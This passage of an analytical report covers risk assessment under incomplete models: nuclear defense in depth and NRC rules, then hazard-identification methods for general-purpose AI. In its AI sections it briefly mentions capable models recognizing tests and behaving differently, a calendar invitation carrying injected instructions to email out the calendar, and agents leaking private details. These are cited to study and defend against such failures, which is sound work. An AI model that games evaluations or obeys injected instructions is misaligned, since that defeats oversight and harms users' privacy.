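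The Bayesian's argument is stronger in the tank example. The decision changes when the chance of a shared cause passes about 2 percent, so the company can ask its specialists whether the chance is that high. A rating can't replace this calculation. It is more useful for the many assumptions that nobody has time to quantify, and as a warning to a manager who will see only the final number. Neither approach solves the problem of unidentified contributors. A Bayesian needs to add an allowance for them, like the one for new launch vehicles, and a rating can only indicate that the knowledge is weak.

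### Adoption by regulators and standards bodies

Norway's petroleum regulator has defined risk as "the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty". The international standard ISO 31000 defined it in 2009 as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". Neither definition mentions probability or, by itself, requires a rating of knowledge. The acceptance rule in *Black Swans* goes further, but it is guidance from an industry association.

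Researchers have proposed ratings in other fields too. Aven (2019), in *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, suggested calling food safe only if the probabilities of harm are small enough and the knowledge behind them strong enough. Askeland, Flage and Aven (2017) considered security, where many experts avoid probabilities because they think no meaningful ones exist. A rating might let them give a rough probability without making it look better supported than it is.

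Recent work mostly extends the theory. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) carries ratings of knowledge strength through the chain of claims a developer uses to argue that a system is safe. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) uses modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, to separate how strongly a risk is present from whether the evidence meets a chosen standard of knowledge. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from real assessments.

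### Whether the ratings work

No published test seems to show whether independent analysts give the same estimate the same rating, or whether estimates rated weak turn out to be wrong more often than those rated strong. Both questions would be fairly easy to study. Several teams could rate the same analysis independently, and researchers could compare old predictions of common events, such as gas leaks, with what happened. Thekdi and Aven (2025), in *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects*, asked analysts which kinds of risk statement they found most informative, trustworthy and justified, but a survey of opinions can't show whether the ratings are accurate.

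Goerlandt and Reniers (2017), in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*, suggest that analysts may differ over what counts as "much" data or a "very reasonable" assumption. They offer this as a plausible hypothesis but do not test it. Eisinger and colleagues found that the criteria worked rather well in Bergen but remained somewhat ambiguous. Each of the four criteria has three possible scores, which gives 81 combinations, but the rule for combining the scores assigns no category to the 22 combinations with at least two weak scores and at least one strong one.

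Flage and Aven's rule covers every combination but is very strict. As Goerlandt and Reniers object, only one of the 81 combinations gives an overall rating of strong. Another 15 give moderate and 65 give weak. (They print 16 and 64, a small miscount.) Some versions of the method move a risk up a category, from low to medium or from medium to high, whenever the knowledge is less than strong. Nearly every risk could then move up, and managers would have trouble telling which ones to deal with first. (The combinations are not equally common in practice, so the effect may be smaller than the count suggests.)

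The strictness can also lower a rating when an analyst does an extra check. Suppose the analyst has good data, reasonable assumptions and agreement among experts, and doesn't need a model. The knowledge is rated strong. If the analyst then adds a crude model as a check, the rating can fall to weak, even though the data, assumptions and agreement haven't changed. Reporting the four scores separately would avoid this.

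A more serious weakness is that analysts can rate only what they have noticed. According to *A new framework to identify and assess hidden assumptions*, unidentified assumptions can create false confidence, and analysts are more likely to miss them in complex situations. A list of assumptions can therefore be incomplete in the same way as a list of scenarios. For example, an analyst in the 1950s who was asked whether natural gas could explode in the open air could have cited experiments and accepted opinion, and might well have rated the knowledge strong.

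## Using defense in depth and safety margins when the model may be incomplete

A regulator has to approve or refuse changes at a nuclear plant even though its analysts may have missed some possible accidents. The NRC therefore requires protection that doesn't depend on a complete list of them. This protection includes defense in depth and safety margins. Defense in depth is the use of several successive safeguards so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. A safety margin is the distance between expected conditions and the conditions at which something fails.

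The rules for weighing these protections alongside a PRA are in the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), which engineers call Regulatory Guide 1.174. It covers owners who want to change the requirements and commitments in their license, and it has five principles:

1. The change meets current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
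2. It is consistent with defense in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The owner monitors the effects of the change.

The PRA result bears mainly on the fourth principle, and a good result there does not make up for failing the others. The NRC notes that it could have dropped every requirement not strictly needed for adequate protection of the public. It chose a stricter policy because of uncertainty and because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

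### Limits on increases in risk

For the fourth principle, the NRC compares the PRA result with these guidelines, given here in core-damaging accidents per million reactor-years:

| Increase from the change | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Considers it without requiring a calculated total, but looks for ways to reduce risk if the total may be well above 100 |
| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the owner can show that the total is below 100 |
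| Above 10 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. All the limits are approximate, and the NRC reviews an application more closely as its results approach them. The NRC also tracks the cumulative effect of changes, because ten increases of 0.9 would add up to 9.

The guidelines assume a PRA that covers all hazards and operating modes. At the 2012 plant in the Level 3 project, the total of 65 from internal events and floods would have allowed an increase of up to 10, but the full-power total of 151 would have limited any increase to 1.

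An owner whose PRA has gaps like these can screen out the missing items, model them, narrow the change or accept stricter limits. Stricter limits could also allow for unknown omissions. For instance, a regulator who believed that C was 0.5 could lower the limit on the total from 100 to 50. But the NRC gives no factor for this and considers the size of an unanalyzed contribution difficult, if not impossible, to determine. Drouin and colleagues instead address unknown omissions through measures such as safety margins and a program of monitoring, feedback and corrective action.

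### Four layers and seven considerations

The NRC divides a plant's defenses into four layers: a robust design that avoids disturbances and survives hazards, systems that prevent core damage after a disturbance, a containment that holds in radioactive material, and protection of the public through remote siting, shelter and evacuation. An owner has to consider seven points about how a change would affect them:

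1. Keep a reasonable balance among the layers.
2. Don't rely too heavily on activities such as inspections and training in place of built-in features.
3. Keep enough duplicate, independent and diverse equipment for how often the plant will need it and how bad a failure would be.
4. Keep adequate defenses against common-cause failure.
5. Keep several barriers around the radioactive material.
6. Keep sufficient defenses against human error.
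7. Continue to meet the intent of the plant's design criteria.

The owner may use PRA results to help argue that the layers are still balanced, but may not rely on them alone, because a PRA omits unforeseen failure mechanisms.

Analysts at the fictional plant from the first example listed 25 core-damaging accidents per million reactor-years and missed a flood that causes another 100. Suppose the containment fails early in 10 percent of accidents and a cheaper maintenance plan would raise this to 12 percent. For the listed accidents alone, large early releases would rise from 2.5 to 3 per million reactor-years. This increase of 0.5 is within the guidelines, which allow up to 1 if the total is below 10. With the flood included, releases would rise from 12.5 to 15, so both the increase and the total would be too high. Analysts can't see this in the PRA because it omits the flood, but a reviewer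 who asks whether the plan weakens a whole layer of defense may still object to it.

### Why a layer can stop an unlisted accident

A containment building must hold in steam, gas and radioactive material, and much of what this requires is the same whatever started the accident. In the example plant, a containment that works nine times out of ten cuts large early releases from 125 to 12.5 per million reactor-years, even though nobody anticipated the flood.

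Safety margins work in a similar way. During the Three Mile Island accident, hydrogen from the damaged core burned inside the containment and raised the pressure by about 28 pounds per square inch. Engineers had designed the building for about 60, mainly to withstand the steam from a large pipe break. It also survived the burn, which they had not planned for, because the burn stressed the building through pressure too, and the pressure stayed below the design limit.

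The spare capacity would not have helped against an open valve, which can release radioactive material at any pressure. Margins can also shrink unnoticed, as when boric acid corroded through the thick steel of the Davis-Besse reactor lid. Some margins stop protecting abruptly once they are exceeded. A sea wall built one meter higher than the expected wave may be useless against a wave two meters higher than expected, which could flood everything behind the wall at once.

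Monitoring can catch slow losses of margin if staff measure the right thing. The NRC wants owners to detect declining performance long before it threatens the public. That requirement is sensible for corrosion, but it offers little protection against a dam that fails without warning.

Layers help least when the cause of the accident also disables them. If the flood in the example disables the containment's cooling and the containment always fails as a result, large early releases come to 2.5 from the listed accidents and 100 from the flood. C is then about 0.02 for releases, compared with 0.2 for core damage. The model may therefore be least complete for the accidents that get past every layer.

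### Three layers with a shared cause of failure

Suppose that each of three layers fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a single cause that disables all three. That cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. Each layer also fails by itself with a probability of 0.009, so the probability of losing all three is approximately:

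0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

The protection is a thousand times weaker than the first calculation suggests. Here is how it compares with some possible improvements:

| Arrangement | Probability that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three layers, a tenth of failures shared | 1 in 1,000 |
| A fourth layer with the same shared cause | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three layers, a hundredth of failures shared | About 1 in 10,000 |
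| Three layers, a tenth of failures shared, plus an independent fourth that fails once in 10 demands | 1 in 10,000 |

A fourth layer of the same kind adds almost no protection, whereas a crude layer that works differently makes the system ten times safer, even though it fails ten times as often as a layer of the existing kind.

Testing the layers one at a time won't reveal the shared cause, because each layer fails once in 100 demands with or without it. By the rule for software tests, engineers would need about 3,000 joint demands without a triple failure to be 95 percent confident that the probability of one is below 1 in 1,000. They usually have to look for shared causes by tracing cables, water supplies and maintenance crews, and they can miss some. The NRC has owners either defend against the cause itself, such as a flood, or remove whatever links the components, such as a shared room.

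### Portable equipment after Fukushima

In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered the owners of American nuclear plants to prepare for losing all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water from a river, lake or sea at the same time. Owners had to show that they could keep the cores and used fuel cool and the containments intact at every reactor on a site at once, but they did not have to predict which external event would cause the losses.

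The resulting strategies, called FLEX, have three stages. Operators first use installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored at the site, and finally bring in more equipment from elsewhere, including from two national depots. The NRC made the requirement a permanent regulation in 2019.

For the example plant, this kind of planning would have meant asking what to do if the power line, the generator and the steam-driven pump all failed, which nobody needs to think of a flood to ask. If the staff could connect a portable pump in time in nine floods out of ten, floods would cause 10 accidents per million reactor-years instead of 100.

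But if they kept the pump in a shed on the same low ground, it would flood too. Owners still need a list of hazards to decide what the shed must withstand. The equipment is also of little use if an accident damages the core before anyone can connect it, and it depends on people working in bad conditions. The NRC prefers permanently installed systems for this reason, and gives temporary power supplies as an example of a measure owners should not rely on too heavily.

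### Fixed layers or layers sized to the uncertainty

Engineers disagree about whether layers of defense should be required. *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999) is a letter from the NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. An attached paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues names two views.

On the structuralist view, designers repeatedly ask "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" and add protection against that failure. Certain layers, such as a containment and an emergency plan, are required no matter how low the PRA's estimate of accident probability is.

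On the rationalist view, analysts first set numerical limits and use a PRA to check that the plant meets them. They then examine the uncertainties, especially those from an incomplete model, and add whatever protection is needed to compensate. They require a containment, like any other safety feature, only if this analysis shows that it is needed.

Suppose a new reactor has a calculated core damage frequency of 5 per million reactor-years. Even with no containment, it could have at most 5 large early releases per million reactor-years, half the NRC's benchmark of 10. (Such a low frequency is plausible, since the AP1000's figure for internal events is about 0.4.) But if the model captures only a fifth of the core damage frequency (C = 0.2), the true frequency is 25 and the reactor without containment exceeds the benchmark. A containment that fails one time in ten would reduce releases to 2.5.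 A rationalist could still require a containment to allow for omissions from the model, but would need some idea of how large they are.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested limiting both the PRA result and its uncertainty. Designers would add layers of defense until they met both limits. The committee recognized that a PRA leaves some uncertainties unquantified and proposed making the uncertainty limit strict enough to allow for them. This could help with uncertainties that the model includes, but it is a poor guide for unknown omissions because the uncertainty band does not include them.

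Sorensen and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the NRC would keep the structuralist view for the main layers and use the rationalist view for details below them. Specific precautions would still apply where a PRA omits something altogether. For example, fire PRAs at the time left out smoke damage, so the NRC might require barriers to stop smoke from spreading.

They expected the rationalist view to provide the better foundation eventually, once PRAs could adequately treat most of what matters. But nobody can confirm that a PRA has reached that point when its omissions are unknown, so the compromise seems better as a permanent arrangement than as a temporary one.

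### Cost, false assurance and when to stop

Extra layers of defense cost money, and regulators can justify almost any requirement by citing unknown risks. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" had delayed changes including new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes and rules for digital control systems.

The cost of a layer is easier to judge if its benefit includes unlisted accidents. In the Level 3 project, the expected economic damage within 50 miles of the plant was $230,000 a year for all hazards at full power. A safeguard that halved it would save $115,000 a year, so on this measure it would not be worth $200,000 a year. If it also halved the damage from unmodeled accidents, the saving would be:

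$115,000 ÷ C

This exceeds $200,000 when C is below about 0.58. The regulator still has to judge whether C is above or below 0.58, but that is easier than estimating it exactly. The calculation also shows that a safeguard doesn't deserve the extra credit if it works against only one listed accident, because it saves no more when C is low.

Another objection is that people may trust a plant because it has many layers and stop looking for ways around them. Sorensen and colleagues concede that designers who considered systems separately missed some important accidents until PRAs revealed them. In one of these, high-pressure water from the reactor breaks into low-pressure pipes outside the containment, defeating two barriers at once. Extra equipment can also introduce faults. At Turkey Point, the self-test meant to make the load sequencers more reliable stopped them from responding.

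These are good reasons to use a PRA to check the layers, perhaps above all for shared causes of failure. They are weaker reasons to remove a layer, because an analyst who missed a shared cause would also have left it out of the calculation that showed the layer was unnecessary.

The hardest objection to answer is that there is no clear point at which a plant has enough defenses. Sorensen and colleagues admit that neither view has a reliable test for this, and that both end with knowledgeable people discussing the risks and agreeing on what to require. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC largely avoids the problem by presuming that the existing plant has adequate defenses and asking only whether a change would weaken them. This works for an existing plant but doesn't help in deciding how many layers a new design needs.

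A formal test of whether defense in depth is adequate has also met resistance. When the NRC drafted the current guide, the Nuclear Energy Institute objected that the guide's defense-in-depth factors might be too prescriptive, and pointed out that the Commission had decided in 2016 against formal agency-wide criteria for adequacy. Southern Company's *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* (2019) sets out a method for evaluating adequacy in new types of reactor. Such a method can make these judgments more consistent, but reviewers can still assess only the weaknesses they have found.

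### US rule changes in 2025 and 2026

American plants already use PRA results to relax many requirements. By the end of September 2025, the NRC had approved 65 applications letting plants use a real-time risk calculation to extend certain repair deadlines temporarily, up to a maximum of 30 days, according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*.

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directs the NRC to speed up licensing and overhaul its regulations. In December 2025 the agency proposed expiry dates for several rules that it considered obsolete. According to ANS's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*, one of these was the aircraft assessment rule, which requires designers of new reactors to examine how the crash of a large airliner would affect the plant. That rule resembles a structuralist requirement, because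 designers have to consider the crash without first showing that it is likely.

A much larger proposal followed in July 2026. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as saying that the proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC's August 2026 presentation, *Executive Order 14300*, describes three changes that directly concern defense in depth and safety margins.

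The first would classify events by how often they start. The most frequent would get the traditional conservative analysis. For rarer events, analysts could assume realistic conditions and that all equipment works unless the event disables it, though they would have to examine uncertainties and abrupt losses of margin. The rarest would get no regulatory treatment unless a regulation specifically requires it. This would save effort on remote events, but it would rely more on frequency estimates, which are least reliable for rare events. Assuming that other equipment works also leaves out coincidences like the one at Vogtle in 1990, when a truck cut the power while one generator was disassembled.

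Another change would let owners use PRA results to show that a modification is minor enough to make without the NRC's prior approval. In 1999, the advisory committee complained about the delay in adding risk criteria to this rule. If the PRA omits accidents the modification affects, there may be no outside reviewer to notice the omission. The NRC has asked for comments on whether the change would work for plants with digital systems.

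Owners could also propose risk-informed alternatives to specific acceptance criteria. They would not have to show the special circumstances required for an exemption, but they would have to meet a higher standard by providing the same level of safety. If they demonstrate this with PRA results alone, however, they could give up protection against accidents the PRA omits without changing the calculated risk.

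Together, these proposals would move the NRC toward the rationalist view. The agency expected to publish the final rule in December 2026.

The NRC has already finished a narrower rule. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants for commercial licenses can now use test data and analyses from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorized. The NRC will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently. Test data may expose problems that no analyst listed, although a short demonstration is unlikely to reveal rare ones.

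Another proposal, from September 2026, includes a more graded approach to earthquake design. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that it would also revise how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants. FLEX was one such requirement. If the revision raises the burden of proof, the NRC could find it harder to order a similar safeguard after another unexpected accident, when the PRAs may not yet include that type of accident.

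## Searching for ways a general-purpose AI system could cause harm

A reactor analyst can use the NRC's standard list of hazards and work backward from a known end point, melted fuel. Nobody has an equivalent list or end point for a general-purpose AI system, which can do many tasks its developer did not specify in advance. The same system may write software, answer medical questions and send email. It may also harm people who have never used it, as happened in most of the incidents studied in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025).

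*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that published scenarios still tend to cover a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually skip part of the path from cause to harm. Analysts can search more widely in several ways.

### Harm taxonomies

The simplest way to search is to take a harm taxonomy, a sorted list of kinds of harm, and ask whether the system could cause each one. The largest collection is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which sorts risks from published frameworks into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, leaks of private information and environmental harm. The March 2026 version has 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

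The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Only 7 percent of frameworks include risks from interactions between AI systems. A developer who relies on one framework will therefore probably miss whole categories of risk. Checking against all 24 subdomains is an easy way to find them.

However, Slattery and colleagues built the 24 subdomains by adapting an existing taxonomy until it fitted the risks they had collected. If all 74 documents omit a harm, the subdomains probably omit it too. The entries are also categories rather than scenarios, so a developer who reads "Fraud" still has to work out who would defraud whom, and which feature of the system would help. The repository does not cover likelihoods, severities or how risks interact.

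### Searching by aspects of the system

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They propose a systematic sample instead. Analysts first divide the system and its surroundings into "aspects" of four kinds:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of software vulnerabilities
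- affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and surroundings that let the system act
- impact domains, the parts of life where harm could occur

They then examine the aspects in three ways. In bottleneck analysis, they hold everything else fixed and ask what harm becomes possible if one aspect reaches its highest plausible level. In competence-incompetence analysis, they look for harm the system could cause by doing something unwanted well or by failing at something wanted. In interaction analysis, they ask what two aspects could do together that neither could do alone. Finally, they trace each path from the system to the harm, and then from the harm back to the system.

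This is a good way to find misuse and dangerous combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Fifty aspects make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend relying on known and imagined threats for the larger groups instead of checking them all. They also chose breadth over depth in their taxonomy and included specific hazards only as examples, so analysts have to think of the rest themselves.

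### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works backward from losses to the unsafe commands that could lead to them, and then to the causes of those commands. Engineers also use it to look for unsafe commands in reactor software. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies it to advanced AI, where commands can come from people, filters and monitoring software as well as from the AI model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) extends the method to the development of AI systems, where a harmful decision may come long before release.

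Mylius found that the leading developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. He also cites a Google pilot study on service reliability, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, but losses are much easier to define for service reliability than for general-purpose AI.

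STPA is best at finding problems with timing, missing feedback and conflicts between safeguards. It is less good at finding losses that analysts did not list at the start. In Mylius's demonstration, the hazards came from an existing threat model.

### Expert red teaming

In red teaming, experts try to make the system do something harmful and record what works. They might choose a goal such as stealing data, try different prompts and tools, and repeat the attack after the developer fixes the problem. A successful attack proves that at least one path to harm exists, which a taxonomy cannot do.

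A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that testers often can't tell whether they have drawn out everything the system can do, and that more capable models may recognize a test and behave differently. Analysts also can't apply the rule for software tests to a run of failed attacks to get an upper limit on how often the system will cause harm, because neither red teamers nor attackers sample real use at random. Red teaming is also much better at finding harms that appear within a session than harms that build up over years, such as falling trust in institutions.

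### Scenarios from language models

Analysts can also describe a system to a language model and ask it for possible uses, victims and harms, then remove duplicates and nonsense. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) lists several tools for this. ExploreGen generates possible uses of an AI system and rates them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. FarSight shows developers news about related incidents while they build a prototype.

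Newer tools make more use of real cases. Researchers use *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, to suggest test scenarios and find gaps in software-generated test sets. *RiskLens* (2026) matches past incidents to a new product so that the product's assessors can consider them.

An AI model can write hundreds of scenarios in minutes, but a long list doesn't necessarily cover more of the possible harms, and ten lists from the same model may all have the same gaps. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to the kind of AI tool that performs STPA and found hazards in the tool's own use. For example, a tampered description of the system being analysed could steer the whole analysis away from a danger.

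### One agent, two lists

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent has tools to list events, change an event and send email. In the paper's example, which involves no attacker, the user adds a private medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why.

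Suppose a company deploys this agent. To apply STPA, Doshi and colleagues first identify the people affected and what they value, then define a loss for each value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The user's colleagues value prompt notice, so another is a late or missing message. Analysts can then go through the commands and ask how each could cause a loss.

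The table compares some results of that search with some from the aspect-based search. Apart from the medical appointment, the scenarios are fictional.

| Scenario | How STPA might find it | How the aspect-based search might find it |
|---|---|---|
| An email reveals the user's medical appointment | The agent sends an email it should not send | Incompetence: poor judgment about privacy |
| An outsider's invitation contains instructions to email them the calendar | False information reaches the agent | Affordance: outsiders can put text in the calendar |
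| The agent notifies only some of the people invited | The agent stops sending too soon | Not found |
| The agent announces a change before saving it, and the save fails | The agent acts in the wrong order | Not found |
| The agent infers a secret merger from meetings with lawyers and mentions it | Not found | Bottleneck: inference at its highest plausible level |
| The agent is so persuasive that colleagues keep giving up important work | Not found | Competence: success at something unwanted |
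| Two companies' agents keep moving the same meeting in response to each other | Not found | Interaction: automatic rescheduling and automatic email |

The lists differ because each method leads analysts to look in different places. Analysts using STPA go through the agent's commands one by one, so they notice problems of order and completeness. Those using the aspect-based search ask what else the agent could do, so they notice abilities that nobody intended to use. Neither method prevents analysts from finding what the other finds. For example, an STPA team might well have found the endless rescheduling if it had included the other company's agent in its map. Neither list includes the case of a manager using the agent to find out which employees are interviewing elsewhere.

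Doshi and colleagues then turn the privacy requirement into a rule, enforced by separate software, that no email may contain details that are private from its recipient. Information that the agent derives from private details also counts as private. If the data is labeled correctly, the rule would also stop the merger leak, which the STPA list doesn't include. A rule against an outcome can work without a complete list of causes, as a containment building does.

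The analysts deliberately chose an agent with one job because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent. If the agent could also browse the web, write software and make payments, both lists would be far longer, and the analysts would have less reason to think the lists were nearly complete.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The safety and security part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most advanced ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories must follow a structured process to identify a model's systemic risks (Measure 2.1) and develop scenarios for each one (Measure 2.2).

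Under Measure 2.1, a signatory lists possible risks, taking account of serious incidents with its own and similar models, and decides which ones are systemic. It must also include four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This requirement resembles the NRC's standard list of hazards and prevents a developer from leaving out the best-known dangers. But the Code has no numerical test for whether a list is complete, and signatories judge for themselves how many scenarios are appropriate.

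In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognize that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A list of scenarios could not conclusively rule out that risk by itself.

The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

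The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their obligations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November.

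### Why reading a list is a poor test

The obvious way to check a list is to ask experts what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people notice omissions. They showed participants a fault tree of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each branch would be the cause. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants who saw the full tree attributed an average of 7.8 percent of starting failures to the seventh branch.

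Other participants saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to 46.8 percent, but participants gave it 14 percent. In a version without the battery, the fuel system and other engine faults, "all other problems" should have risen to 61.1 percent, and participants gave it 22.7 percent. They moved only about a sixth of the missing probability into that category in the first case and just over a quarter in the second.

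Professional mechanics also largely overlooked the missing branches. In another experiment, splitting one branch into two made people judge it more important, although its content was the same.

If mechanics can overlook the ignition system, expert approval of a list of AI harms is weak evidence that the list is complete. A better check would be to have a second team write its own list before seeing the first.

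### Comparing two teams' lists

Analysts can also use two independent lists to estimate how many scenarios both teams missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biologists who mark the fish in one catch and count how many marked ones turn up in the next.

Suppose that one team finds 60 scenarios, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found 20 of the first team's 60, or a third. If it found a third of all scenarios, its 50 are a third of the total:

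total ≈ 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150

Together the teams have found 60 + 50 − 20, or 90, different scenarios out of an estimated 150, so they have missed about 60. List coverage is 90 ÷ 150, or 60 percent. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the 95 percent range for the total is about 110 to 185 from chance alone.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. But both teams will probably find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. In an extreme case, the teams might be able to find only 150 scenarios and have no chance of finding another 300. They would still find 60 and 50 scenarios, with 20 in common, and the estimate would still be 150, although the true total was 450.

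The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on cyberattacks and the other on biology, they might have only 5 scenarios in common, which gives an estimate of 600. The two lists for the calendar agent have this problem, because the two methods lead analysts to look in different places.

Someone also has to judge when two descriptions count as the same scenario. A lenient judge who finds 30 matches would estimate 100 scenarios in total, while a strict judge who finds 10 would estimate 300. The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning that scenarios are missing. A small overlap between teams with the same task is good evidence that many scenarios remain, but a large overlap may only mean that both teams thought of the same obvious ones.

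### Estimating the chance of a new kind of incident

Analysts with a record of incidents can use a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during and after the Second World War. Suppose that a database contains 200 incidents, 30 of which are the only one of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident will be of a new type is:

30 ÷ 200 = 0.15

To see why, suppose we remove one incident at random and treat it as the next to arrive. In 30 cases out of 200, its type would appear nowhere else in the database.

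Unlike the simple capture-recapture formula, this method works when some types are much rarer than others. But its estimate is still inaccurate if some types are harder to notice or report. For example, slightly biased advice may continue for years without ever producing an incident report, whereas a fake video of a politician makes the news the same day. The 15 percent applies only to the next *reported* incident, and only if systems and their uses stay much the same. The result also depends on how broadly analysts define each type.

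Neither method measures severity, so neither can give the risk coverage, C. Suppose that incidents of known types cause one unit of harm on average. If new types cause 100 units, the expected harm from the next incident is:

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 100 = 15.85

Known types account for 0.85 of this, so C is about 0.05. If new types cause only a tenth of a unit, C is about 0.98. The Good-Turing estimate is 15 percent in both cases.

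### Checking lists against real incidents

Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers and researchers write about with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. They took the developers' lists of risks from model descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the researchers' lists from an earlier version of the MIT repository.

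| Kind of harm | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Both groups' lists include malicious use and misinformation, so Rao and colleagues go too far in concluding that both groups have blind spots for these harms. A category's share of a list isn't a prediction of its share of incidents, and news reports rarely capture slow harms such as rising inequality. A clearer problem is that many developers have no list. About 85 percent of the 64,116 model descriptions with a section on risks had nothing substantive in that section, usually because the developer had left the default template unchanged.

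Li and colleagues come closer to testing coverage. They combined two earlier harm taxonomies, then manually classified 499 incidents involving generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video). Of the 41 harms on their final list, only one, "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the earlier literature they reviewed.

The figure of 40 out of 41 may overstate how well the earlier taxonomies anticipated new events, because the coders started with the old categories and may have fitted the events into them. Some of those taxonomies also drew on reported incidents, so they weren't true forecasts. The list of causes needed much more work than the list of outcomes. Li and colleagues began with a taxonomy of engineering failures and had to add several ways people misuse AI, because so many incidents involved them.

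Neither study counted how many later incidents were missing from an earlier list of risks. Rao and colleagues had the data to do so, because they had extracted 474 distinct risks from developers' descriptions up to October 2022 and their incident data ran to January 2025.

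## Capabilities and uses of language models found only after release

Researchers, users and journalists have documented several surprises that emerged only after language models were released. In some cases, a model already had an ability that nobody had elicited. In others, people added an ability later with better prompts, tools or further training. Sometimes the developer knew roughly what the model could do but not what people would use it for, or how much harm a rare effect would cause among hundreds of millions of users.

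Analysts need to search more widely if they never thought of a harm, but if they considered it and set it aside, they need better tests or better judgment.

### Step-by-step prompting

When OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3 in 2020, it emphasized few-shot prompting, in which the user shows the model a few solved examples before asking a question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., January 2022) reported that large models did much better at arithmetic if the examples included the intermediate steps as well as the answers.

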